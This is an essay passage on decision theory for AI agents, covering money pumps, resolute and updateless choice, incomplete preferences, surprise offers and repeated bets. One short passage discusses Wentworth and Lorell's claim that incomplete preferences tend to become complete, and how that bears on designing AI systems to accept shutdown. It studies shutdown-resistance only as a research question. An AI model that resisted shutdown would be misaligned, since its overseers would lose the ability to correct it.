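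On another account, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it really does want the million on the branch. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument against the original preferences, since the agent had to abandon them to be safe. He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that the original tree did not contain. If we add that option, we may also give it a price, say $20,000. Changing its preferences would then leave the agent with $980,000, worth 0.98, while paying the dealer $9,800 to withdraw his offer is worth 0.9902, so the agent pays the dealer, as before.

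The same reply applies to the suggestion that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Making itself unable to depart would be a further option, which the agent might have to pay for. Gustafsson also thinks the suggestion doesn't match experience, because someone who intends to refuse an offer can still accept it.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans. Some writers express this as a second-order preference for steadfastness, but the axioms apply to the agent's overall preferences, so Gustafsson treats it as an ordinary preference for outcomes such as "$1 million, having kept to the plan". He argues that the agent has no reason to care about this, because its reasons for adopting the plan concerned a draw that is now over, and having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Similarly, he argues that if an agent simply wants not to be money-pumped,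 a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost. Gustafsson admits that this argument restricts what a rational agent may want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

On the mildest account, the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the Allais agent, which, as Gustafsson describes it, does prefer the gamble. But it can protect an agent that lacks a preference between its options, so it threatens his argument for completeness. In an online exchange, Gustafsson responded to a version in which the agent has a policy of never taking an option worse than one it has passed up. He replied that, at the later choice, the agent should not care that something better was available earlier, since none of the remaining options is better in that way.

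Thornley, commenting on the 2026 essay, summarises the chapter as a dilemma in which a resolute agent either acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice or gives up the preferences it was supposed to defend. *On The Independence Axiom* answers, in its discussion, that an agent can have preferences about whole trajectories, which stay the same at every point. The agent appears to be in conflict with itself only if we assume its preferences are about the remaining options alone. The essay's example is an investor who maximises long-run growth. Another commenter objects that agents that obey independence also stick to their plans, so the example needs a point where a fresh evaluation would depart from the plan.

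The Allais agent provides that point, and Machina's description of it avoids both sides of the dilemma. The agent prefers the million both before the draw and on the branch, and it attaches no value to plans as such. Gustafsson's remaining claim is that an agent should not care about a chance that has gone. Many people will find this compelling, but it restates separability, now with support from an intuition about sunk costs. His chapter is much stronger against an agent that is tempted by the gamble.

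The same commenter also objects that an agent that ignores separability, like the victim of a money pump, seems to forgo a benefit, since it passes up the option it would rank higher if it considered only what is still possible. But the commenter assumes that the agent's own standard is to consider only what is still possible, and Machina's agent rejects that standard.

### Updateless choice

Researchers on decision theory for artificial agents reached a similar idea by a different route. When an ordinary agent sees a coin land tails, it ignores what would have happened on heads. An updateless agent works out which policy does best across all the possibilities it recognised beforehand, and follows that policy even after it sees tails. It still uses the observation, because a policy may prescribe different acts for heads and tails, but it continues to count the outcomes on heads when it evaluates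 policies.

In the standard example, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $100. On heads, he pays the agent $10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails will refuse, since paying gains it nothing. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing. An updateless agent that values money linearly therefore pays the $100.

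In a December 2022 comment on the LessWrong post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued from this idea that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake. He claimed that reflectively stable agents are updateless, whereas, as far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that an agent stops caring about the possible worlds in which its observation went differently. He illustrated this with a version of the Allais tree by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the reader sees the result of a coin toss, updates on it, and compares the remaining options.

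*On The Independence Axiom* connects this claim to McClennen's theory. It equates updating with the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence requires, and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate the axiom. The link to resolute choice is sound, because an agent that keeps its million because of tickets 12 to 100 still gives weight to a branch that did not occur. But updateless choice by itself gives no reason to violate independence. The agent that pays the predictor is maximising expected utility, but it chooses among policies where an updating agent would choose among acts. As a commenter on the essay points out, such an agent may seem to violate the axiom in a single act yet obey it in its choice of policy.

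Where there is no predictor, the difference disappears altogether for an expected utility maximiser. If it reaches a branch with probability p, the expected utility of its policy is

p × (expected utility on the branch) + (1 − p) × (expected utility elsewhere).

When an agent maximizes expected utility, its choice on a branch affects only the part of the total multiplied by p, the probability of reaching that branch. The best policy for the whole tree therefore includes whatever is best on that branch considered on its own. However much an agent cares about branches it can no longer reach, it will choose as if they had never existed, unless its ranking of lotteries already violates independence.

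Garrabrant's remark about every argument for utility also needs testing. The essay discusses a 2012 case in which Benja Fallenstein imagines a genie choosing among lookup tables, each listing what to do in every conceivable situation. The genie picks a whole policy, as an updateless agent does, and Fallenstein still concludes that it must maximise expected utility. She argues that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, it should look better already.

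The essay objects that the genie stands outside time, unlike an agent that makes one choice after another. A commenter replies that resolute and updateless agents do too, which seems right, since they also judge complete policies from a single starting point. Machina has a better objection to Fallenstein. Fallenstein's principle assumes that one can evaluate a course of action after one outcome without considering what would have happened under the other. An agent that rejects separability will not accept this assumption. To that extent, Garrabrant is right that the assumption is present even when nobody updates.

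The commenter who criticised the growth example accepts that an agent can drop the independence axiom and avoid a sure loss by giving up separability, but finds little in the essay to show that it should. The essay does appeal to the number of rival theories that relax independence. Thornley answers that rank-dependent utility (except Buchak's version) and Kahneman and Tversky's cumulative prospect theory were meant to describe how people choose. The reply is that descriptive and normative work converge. But many people make the Allais choices, so any accurate description of how people choose has to relax the axiom, and agreement among such descriptions is not evidence about what is rational.

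Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, says in a comment on the essay that the theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. His original write-up nevertheless used expected utility maximisation for uncertainty about mathematics, though he noted that this was a temporary placeholder. As far as he knows, the problem is still open.

It is also hard to say what would count as a violation of independence for a thoroughly updateless agent. The axiom constrains how an agent's preferences over one pair of lotteries relate to its preferences over another. An agent that chooses one policy for its entire existence chooses from only one menu, so to apply the axiom we have to ask what it would have chosen from menus it never faces.

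### Resoluteness in a machine

A resolute agent has to fix its plan at some starting time, and its choices can depend on which time that is. A critic in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom* dislikes resolute choice because it adds this special time, which the critic says makes sense only in toy worlds that begin when the game does. An artificial agent could fix its plan during training, at deployment (when a developer releases it for use), or at the beginning of each task.

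Suppose a fair coin is flipped before the Allais tree begins. On heads, the agent gets $5 million immediately, and on tails, the official draws a ticket. The risk-weighted agent, with the same r and utilities as before, values the two plans as follows.

| Where the plan starts | Safe plan | Risky plan | Choice on the 11% branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin toss | 1.25 | 1.29 | Gamble |
| After tails, before the draw | 1 | 0.99 | $1 million |
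| On the branch | 1 | 1.65 | Gamble |

The good chance on heads makes the agent willing to risk the million on tails. When the calculation leaves out heads, the agent prefers the guarantee, and when it also leaves out tickets 12 to 100, the agent prefers the gamble again. The three rows could represent training, deployment and a single task. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would take the gamble in every row, so its designers would not need to settle the question.

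None of the three starting points is obviously right. An agent that plans from training would have to let its caution in one user's task depend on how well things might have gone in tasks it never received. An agent that plans from the start of each task avoids this, but it makes a new plan for each one. Suppose one session ends before the draw, another begins after it, and the agent carries no memory between them. The agent is resolute within each session but still pays the dealer twice, as the naive chooser did.

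To avoid this, the agent has to remember either its policy or enough to work the policy out again. If it stores the policy as a list of what to do in each situation, it then needs to know only which situation it is in. To work the policy out again, it needs the probability of reaching its present position and the lottery it would have faced everywhere else. In the Allais tree, it only has to store the 89% chance of $1 million. In a longer task, the lottery also depends on what the agent would have done on the branches it never reached, so it has to remember its plans for those too.

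Many machines replan at every step. A robot may compute a complete plan, carry out the first action, observe the result and compute a new plan from there. If a risk-weighted robot considers only the future each time it replans, it is a naive chooser. But it can replan at every step and still be resolute if it always scores complete plans from the original starting point, with the closed branches still in the calculation. The plan it adopted at the start then remains the best of those compatible with what it has done so far, so it will arrive at the same plan again, or at one equally good.

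A trained network that maps its history of observations directly to actions may not re-evaluate its options as it acts. If training selected it for its results over whole episodes, it carries out a policy chosen in advance, and so is resolute with respect to the start of an episode without any act of will. Gustafsson doubts that adopting a plan can remove a person's ability to depart from it, but an engineer can build a program with no procedure for reconsidering, so his objections have less force as advice to a designer. He is right that such an agent faces a different decision problem from the one in the money pump, so this does not vindicate the original preferences, but a designer who only wants to avoid the loss can accept that.

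Keeping to a policy makes the agent less flexible. A resolute agent can respond to any observation its plan covers, but it has no instructions for what to do if it discovers that its probabilities were wrong or if someone makes it an offer it did not foresee.

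## When the agent does not know which options will come

The standard argument for independence assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance, because a badly informed agent can lose even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. In a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley describes an agent that can take A now or move on to a later choice, where it expects to find A-plus, a slightly better version. It moves on and finds only A-minus, which is slightly worse than A, and an option that is worse still. It ends up with A-minus because it was wrong about its future options, and its preferences may still satisfy every axiom.

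An AI agent that books travel or negotiates with suppliers rarely knows every offer it will get. In the same discussion, Thornley says he has become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume agents know their options in advance when predicting how advanced systems will behave. Dropping this assumption changes how expected utility compares with its rivals, because agents with some preferences handle unexpected options better than agents with others.

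### Ways of not knowing the menu

An agent that doesn't know which offers will come may still have a probability for each. Nothing important changes then, because one can add to the decision tree a chance event that determines the offers. Suppose the dealer from the Allais tree turns up on the 11% branch only half the time. The sophisticated risk-weighted agent, which would accept his exchange, now faces a 5% chance of $5 million, a 0.5% chance of nothing and otherwise $1 million. It values this at 0.995² + 0.05² ≈ 0.9925, so it will pay up to about $7,475 to keep him away, compared with $9,900 when he was certain to come. The resolute agent still keeps its $1 million without paying.

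An unforeseen offer is different because the agent has never considered it and so has not assigned it any probability. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness.

Agents also change their own menus, for example by signing a contract, deleting a tool or spending a budget. When an expected utility maximiser is the only one making choices, an extra option can't make its position worse, because it can ignore the option. An extra option can have negative value for a sophisticated chooser that breaks independence, which is why this agent pays the dealer to withdraw his offer. If it can edit its own menu, it will spend resources on removing options.

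A commenter on Thornley's post found similar behaviour in an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. The agent can buy A for a penny or take C for free. If it takes C, it will be offered an upgrade to B and then another from B to A, for a penny each. It foresees that taking C would lead to A for two pennies, so it buys A at the start. Without the upgrades, it would sometimes have taken C. The commenter thinks that paying to avoid options is close enough to a sure loss to count against these preferences. Thornley is inclined to call the behaviour irrational, but replies that the agent never settles for something worse than another available option. Another commenter points out that negotiators often pay to have fewer options. They have a good reason, since the other side reacts to what they can do.

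Finally, an adversary may choose the offers. If the agent can predict his strategy, his moves belong in the decision tree like any other event. If it can't, the result may be better evidence about the adversary than about the agent. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book, objects that when only the dealer can look ahead, the more capable party unsurprisingly wins. The dealer also has to know what the agent values. Someone who pays to be moved from city to city in a circle has lost nothing if they wanted the journey. On the other side, a commenter on Thornley's post points out that a sheep can't simply turn down the option of being eaten by a wolf. A rule about which trades to refuse helps an agent only if it is free to refuse them.

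### Why surprise offers do not hurt an expected utility maximiser

Suppose an expected utility maximiser has fixed utilities and updates by conditioning. When it learns that an event has happened, it discards the possibilities in which the event did not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. A short proof shows that this agent can't end up with something dominated by what it had, however many surprise offers it gets.

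Say the agent holds a claim X, which gives it some outcome in every possible case. It learns that event E has happened, and someone unexpectedly offers to exchange X for Y. The exchange affects only the cases in which E happens. In the expected utility of the agent's whole position, those cases count in proportion to P(E), the original probability of E, and the rest of the total stays the same. Since the agent accepts only if Y has the higher expected utility given E, the total rises by

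P(E) × [(expected utility of Y given E) − (expected utility of X given E)].

Each trade the agent would make, including trades on branches that do not occur, adds a positive amount to its total expected utility and leaves the rest of its position unchanged. After any finite number of trades, the total is therefore higher than at the start. A dominated position either pays less in some cases that have positive probability and more in none, or gives worse results with the same probabilities. Either way, its expected utility is lower than the original position's, so the agent can't have ended with it.

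The agent's utilities had to stay the same when the surprise came, and so did the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. The agent did not have to foresee any offer, remember earlier ones or consider what would have happened on another branch.

The proof also assumes that the dealer knows no more than the agent about what will come. Suppose the dealer has seen a coin land heads and offers to sell a ticket for $1 that pays $3 on tails. The agent, which still gives tails a probability of one half, buys it. If the dealer makes this offer only after heads, the agent loses $1 on heads and gains nothing on tails, so it would have been better off ignoring him. It should have treated the offer as evidence, but it can't do that by conditioning if it never gave the offer a probability.

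The proof rules out only losses from trades that the agent judged correctly when it made them. It does not protect an agent that pays for access to later offers and then doesn't get them, as in Thornley's example. The agent may also miss a better offer that would have come if it had waited, though this can happen with any preferences.

### A resolute agent and an unexpected swap

A resolute risk-weighted agent does not have this protection. The following example is a new calculation from the definition of risk-weighted utility, not a published result. It uses r(p) = p² again and measures all prizes and fees in utility.

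There are two prizes. "Safe" is worth 0.64 for certain. "Risky" has an 80% chance of 1 and otherwise gives 0, so the agent values it at 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 and is indifferent between the two. A fair coin decides which prize it gets: risky on heads and safe on tails. The whole gamble has a 90% chance of at least 0.64 and a 40% chance of 1, so the agent values it at

0.9² × 0.64 + 0.4² × 0.36 = 0.5184 + 0.0576 = 0.576.

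This is less than either prize is worth alone. Most of the drop comes from the top outcome, because halving its probability from 80% to 40% cuts its weight to a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.16.

The coin lands heads, and a dealer unexpectedly offers to swap risky for safe at a fee of 0.03. The resolute agent judges the offer by its effect on the whole original gamble. Accepting would give it 0.61 on heads and 0.64 on tails, which is worth 0.61 + 0.5² × 0.03 = 0.6175. That is more than 0.576, so the agent pays the fee.

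If the coin had landed tails, the dealer would have offered to swap safe for risky at the same fee. The whole gamble would then have been risky on both sides, with a fee on tails, and the agent values that gamble at 0.6199. So it would have paid the fee on tails too.

| Offers the agent accepts | Value of the whole gamble |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5760 |
| On heads only | 0.6175 |
| On tails only | 0.6199 |
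| Both | 0.5460 |

An agent that accepts on both sides gets the safe option on heads and the risky one on tails, minus a 0.03 fee either way. Since the coin is fair, this is the original distribution of outcomes minus the fee, so the original stochastically dominates it. The agent doesn't lose in every case, because on heads it may have avoided a risky option that would have paid nothing. Gustafsson's second money pump against the Allais choices also relies on stochastic dominance.

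The resolute agent loses money here because it is wrong about what it would have done on the branch that did not occur. On heads, it assumed that it would have kept the safe prize on tails, when in fact it would have swapped it. A naive risk-weighted agent avoids this mistake because it ignores the other branch, although ignoring that branch lost it money in the Allais tree. On both heads and tails, it compares a prize worth 0.64 with one worth 0.61 after the fee, and refuses. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities values the risky prize at 0.8, so it pays on tails and refuses on heads.

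If the resolute agent foresees both offers, it avoids the loss. It compares the four policies in the table and chooses to accept on tails only, which raises the value of its position from 0.576 to 0.6199. It can also avoid the loss without foreseeing the offers before the toss, as long as it can work out on heads what the dealer would have offered on tails. If it thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that it would have received and accepted the reverse offer on tails, it does better to refuse on heads. So to choose well on heads, it has to estimate how likely it was to receive and accept an offer on tails, which an expected utility maximiser never needs to do.

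The dealer's average profit is 0.03 per toss, but he bears some risk from the prizes he takes and gives. With many copies of the same agent, he can avoid that risk. If one copy's coin lands heads and another's lands tails, he gives the first copy's risky prize to the second and the second's safe prize to the first, and keeps 0.06. Together, the two copies still hold the same prizes.

Agents that like a mixture have the same problem. Machina's parent would rather toss a fair coin for the treat than simply give it to either child. Suppose she has decided to give it to her daughter however a coin lands. The coin lands heads, and someone unexpectedly offers to let her give it to her son instead for ten cents. She judges the offer as if the coin had not yet been tossed, when switching only on heads would give each child an equal chance, so she pays. She would have accepted the same offer on tails,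 so her son gets the treat either way, and she has paid ten cents for a result she likes no better than her original plan.

By the standard definition, the loss does not show that the agent's preferences are irrational, since the agent did not know which offers would come. But the expected utility maximiser had no more information and avoided the loss. A designer who expects the agent to face unforeseen offers therefore has a reason to prefer expected utility maximisation, even if the alternatives are not irrational.

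### When the agent cannot rank its options

Surprise offers can also leave agents with incomplete preferences worse off. Suppose an agent prefers a Fabergé egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but has no preference between either of these and a lost wedding album (B). It starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A-minus. Neither swap gives it something it considers worse than what it gave up, but it ends up with the egg and no dollar. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

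The agent's preferences allowed both trades but required neither. It could have kept the egg and the dollar, or stopped at the album. This argument is therefore weaker than the one against the Allais choices, where the agent's preferences require it to pay.

Gustafsson therefore offers a stronger version, which Thornley sets out in a footnote. By separability, taking A-minus rather than B at the second choice is not irrational, since A is no longer available. But giving up A and then taking A-minus is an irrational sequence, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. So the irrational choice must be giving up A, and a rational agent takes A whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between A-minus and B. Gustafsson uses this principle to build a decision tree in which incomplete preferences force a loss.

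A commenter objects that the principle treats a missing preference as indifference. Suppose someone can't rank apples against bananas, and can take a banana now or move on to a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the principle, they should take the banana. The commenter says this makes sense only if they are bound to pick the worse banana later, or if they prefer the good banana to every gamble between an apple and the worse banana. But they may also be unable to rank the good banana against a gamble that gives an apple with a tiny chance of the worse banana instead.

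Thornley's main reply is a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar for the album won't then take the egg alone. The rule blocks every money pump for completeness, and it never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backward.

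The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options are then worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would have taken A.

Like resolute choice, the rule gives up separability, but the drawback is less serious. The resolute Allais agent refuses a gamble that it would choose if its decision problem started at that branch. The agent with the album does not prefer the egg, so keeping the album does not go against its preferences, however its situation is described.

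Thornley had to amend the rule after a commenter described a case in which an agent turns down X for a better gamble, Y. The gamble turns out badly, and the agent is then offered X-minus, which is worse than X but better than what it now has. The original rule requires the agent to refuse, which is foolish. The amended rule applies only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the option. Taken literally, the amendment lets a dealer restore the money pump by tossing an irrelevant coin between offers, so the agent also has to judge which resolved uncertainties are relevant to the options it is comparing.

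### Petersen's rule for plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) avoids this problem by applying the rule to whole plans, including what the agent will do after each chance event. It starts from a rule in Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another, then every option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and may choose any option that remains. Bradley argues that rationality doesn't require completeness or transitivity, only that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, includes a strict preference.

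Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, adds a condition for sequential choices. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences. It may follow any of these plans unless another of them dominated it at an earlier point. In the egg example, the agent starts with three plans: keep the egg and the dollar, end with the album, or end with the egg alone. Ending with the egg alone is worse than keeping the egg and the dollar. After swapping for the album, the agent has no preference between the album and the egg alone, but the plan of ending with the egg alone was dominated earlier, so the agent keeps the album.

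The rule can also require a trade. Suppose the agent holds A, has no preference between A and B, and knows that it can swap A for B and then B for A-plus. An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers, a policy John Wentworth once suggested, will refuse the first swap and so miss A-plus. Petersen's rule forbids keeping A because A-plus is available, so the agent swaps A for B and then either keeps B or swaps it for A-plus.

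Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain merely because its preferences allow it to. He proves that agents following his rule are invulnerable in decision trees they know, including trees with chance events. For an agent that makes a new plan at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof doesn't need this assumption for an agent that reasons backward. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a puzzle about a scuba holiday and a safari that the chooser can't compare to argue, similarly, that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

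### Whether incomplete preferences complete themselves

An agent that can avoid losses may still have a reason to change its preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Wentworth thereby withdraws an earlier view that such preferences can be stable without causing any loss.

Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. David gives anchovy 3 points, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. John gives pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

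To see how a commitment helps, suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
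| John gives up his veto, David gives up his one time in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject the second arrangement, but the third is better for both because it leaves the share of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever one option is better than another and a third can't be ranked against either. Each random draw fills in a missing preference, and they claim that the process stops only when a utility function describes the whole system. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof, and think it counts against proposals to make AI systems accept being shut down by giving them incomplete preferences.

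The veto rule is easy to criticize, since Thornley had already pointed out that an agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers will miss sure gains. An agent using Petersen's rule would compare whole plans at the start and reject the plan of refusing both swaps, because another plan is better for both friends. It could do this without a contract or a change in its preferences.

But this may only mean that the agent completes its preferences earlier. In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The pizza example supports his objection. An expected utility maximiser might follow the third arrangement if it counted David's points twice and John's once. Anchovy and pepperoni would then each be worth 7 and mushroom 4, so it would always give up mushroom and would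 be willing to toss a coin between the other two. More generally, if an agent can randomise among plans, any plan that no other plan beats for both friends is best under some weighting of their points.

Petersen replies by distinguishing what the agent does from what its preferences require. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay. Given the same choice again, it might go to the water. Wentworth answers that only the behaviour matters for shutdown, whatever other plans the agent might have been willing to follow. I think both are right, but about different questions. Petersen shows that an agent can avoid loss without complete preferences, though within a single known tree, as Wentworth shows, an observer may be unable to tell it from an agent whose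 preferences are complete.

The argument for contracts is much weaker when the agent doesn't know which offers to expect. The third arrangement works because a quarter of the offers are of one kind and three quarters are of the other. If every offer were pepperoni for anchovy, David would lose by giving up his veto even occasionally. If every offer were anchovy for mushroom, John would lose. No arrangement benefits them both regardless of which offers arrive. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they assume shared beliefs about the distribution of offers, and suggest that bets or insurance might help where beliefs differ. An agent facing offers it has never thought of has no such distribution, so it can't work out which commitment would be an improvement.

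An agent's preferences may also become complete without any bargaining. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model a person who learns to rank more pairs of options over time. If the learning satisfies certain axioms, each new ranking extends the previous one, and after finitely many periods the person reaches one of several possible complete orderings. The result assumes a fixed, finite set of options. An agent that keeps meeting new kinds of option may develop new gaps in its preferences as well as close old ones.

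### What the rule needs when the menus are unknown

Thornley's proof that his rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences assumes the agent knows which options it will be offered. Without that assumption, the two can conflict. Suppose a booking agent turns down fare A for fare B, which it can't rank against A. Fare B then disappears, leaving only A-minus, which is worse than A, and an even worse option. The rule forbids both because the agent turned down A, which was better than either. A workable rule has to let the agent take the best remaining option.

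However, the rule works without foresight if the agent can always keep what it has, its strict preferences are transitive, and no relevant news arrives between offers. At the start, the agent has turned down nothing, so what it holds is not worse than anything it has turned down. Each later trade keeps this true, because the rule allows only trades for things that are not worse than anything the agent has turned down or given up.

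The rule also never stops the agent from making a trade it prefers. Suppose the agent holds B and is offered C, which it prefers, but the rule forbids C because C is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier. By transitivity, A is better than B, so the agent already holds something worse than an option it turned down, which the condition rules out. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore face any series of surprise offers without ending up with something worse than it had before, as long as it is allowed to refuse them.

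An agent that can't foresee its options can lose money if its preferences aren't transitive. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. It may choose C over A, then pay a penny to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A. Thornley accepts that this money pump seems to work against such an agent, and that it may be a reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. His rule would prevent the loss, but the agent would have to refuse B, an upgrade it wants, because B is worse than the A it turned down.

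An agent that follows this rule also has to remember the offers it has refused, or at least those it doesn't rank below another, whereas an expected utility maximiser can forget them all. If the agent starts a new session without this record, a dealer can move it from A to B in one session and from B to A-minus, which it ranks below A, in the next.

Remembering refusals also narrows what the agent can do. After choosing A over B, it has to act as if it preferred A to anything worse than B, though it may still have no preference between A and a better version of B. Thornley concedes that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

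Petersen sets limits on this narrowing for an agent that discovers new choices as it goes. If the new choices lead only to results the agent already knew about, the narrowing doesn't occur. If they lead to new results, his extended rule forbids the agent to pick anything worse than something it knew it could have had before. This removes some free choices, but not all. Suppose the agent can compare results only when they are of the same kind, and within each kind prefers the one with more coins. It can still choose freely among the best results of each kind, however many choices it has made.

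These limits apply only to trees without chance events. Petersen leaves cases that combine surprises with chance, such as the coin example, to later work. He adds that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general account of choice under unawareness, even for agents with complete preferences. He refers readers to work by Macé and colleagues (2023) on resolute choice when awareness grows.

In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2020) gives axioms for an agent that plans from the start of a game and takes into account every event it might observe, including those it considers implausible. He presents this as a model of surprises in dynamic decisions. The model covers events the agent thought would never happen, but only if they are in its description of the game, so it does not cover an offer that no one had thought of.

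A designer can also limit what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that globally coherent agents are not the only viable design target, and propose tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. A commenter on Thornley's post suggests a system that does nothing when it recognises that it is outside the conditions it was trained for. Such an agent would pass up many good offers, and it would be safe from bad ones only where doing nothing leaves it with what it already had. If a fare is about to expire, for example, an agent that does nothing loses it.

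## Many gambles in a row

An agent that trades shares or books travel may face thousands of gambles. This suggests an argument for maximising expected utility that involves no dealers or sure losses. Whatever the agent thinks of a single gamble, a long run of them will almost certainly pay close to its average, so the agent may as well judge each gamble by its average. How well this argument holds depends on whether gains and losses add up or multiply from one gamble to the next.

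### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet in which they would call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he guessed right 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

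Samuelson thought this was a mistake. He proved that if an agent maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could bring it to, it must also refuse the sequence. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happened in the first 99, the agent would rather not make the hundredth, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

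The condition on wealth is very demanding. For the colleague, it must hold at every wealth level from $10,000 below his present wealth to $20,000 above it. Under the utility function u(w) = −exp(−aw), an agent's attitude to a bet never changes with its wealth. An agent with this function refuses Samuelson's bet only if a is above about 0.0048 per dollar. It would then also refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $145 or winning any sum, however large.

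The colleague was probably less extreme. Suppose that every dollar below his starting wealth counts four times as much as a dollar above it. One bet is then worth −100 to him, two are worth −50 and three are worth +37.5. He refuses one or two bets but accepts three or a hundred, which fits Samuelson's report that he would have turned down two tosses. He also satisfies independence, because his utility function over final wealth is fixed. The theorem doesn't apply to him, because he would accept a single bet after a few wins. Samuelson allowed for such cases in a footnote, and Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, later gave examples of expected utility maximisers who accept a long run of bets they would refuse singly. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies this question for agents that become less cautious as they grow richer.

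### The same answers without independence

The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² gives the same answers as the colleague, but for a different reason. If its utility is the number of dollars it has, it values one bet at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25. Because this utility is linear, the agent refuses the bet at every level of wealth. This meets Samuelson's condition, yet the agent accepts a hundred bets.

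| Bets taken as a package | Average gain | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about $491,500 |

Samuelson's proof assumes that an agent that would refuse a bet on its own would also refuse it as the hundredth in a series. This agent would accept the hundredth bet, because adding it to the other 99 raises the value of the package by about $46.

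Repetition makes the agent act on averages only if it judges the bets together. Samuelson stipulated that his colleague would be bound to all hundred bets and would learn only the total. If the bets come one at a time, with the results announced, a sophisticated risk-weighted agent foresees that it will refuse the last. It therefore treats the 99th as the last and refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier bet, so it takes none. A naive agent accepts bets until only two are left, and a resolute agent takes all or nearly all of them.

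### Armstrong's aggregation argument

Stuart Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, turns this averaging into a general argument. He replaces independence with two weaker conditions, both stated on a utility scale chosen in advance. First, if a lottery's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, is small enough compared with its average, the agent must value the lottery at close to that average. Second, the agent must never prefer a lottery to getting its average for certain.

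Suppose the agent will be offered n independent lotteries, each with a positive average β and a standard deviation of at most K. Together they have an average of nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n, because independent variations partly cancel. The ratio of standard deviation to average is at most K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the colleague's bets, this ratio is 3 for one bet, 0.3 for a hundred and 0.03 for ten thousand. Accepting all n lotteries eventually becomes worth almost nβ to the agent. It can't prefer the lower average it would get by refusing more than a small share, so it accepts nearly all of them, as an expected utility maximiser would. If the averages differ but all exceed β, the agent accepts lotteries that make up nearly all of the total average.

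Each condition can fail. If all hundred of the colleague's bets depend on the same coin toss, they amount to a single bet to win $20,000 or lose $10,000, which the risk-weighted agent values at −$2,500. Trades that would all fail in the same crash are linked in the same way, as are the decisions of many copies of an AI system that share an error.

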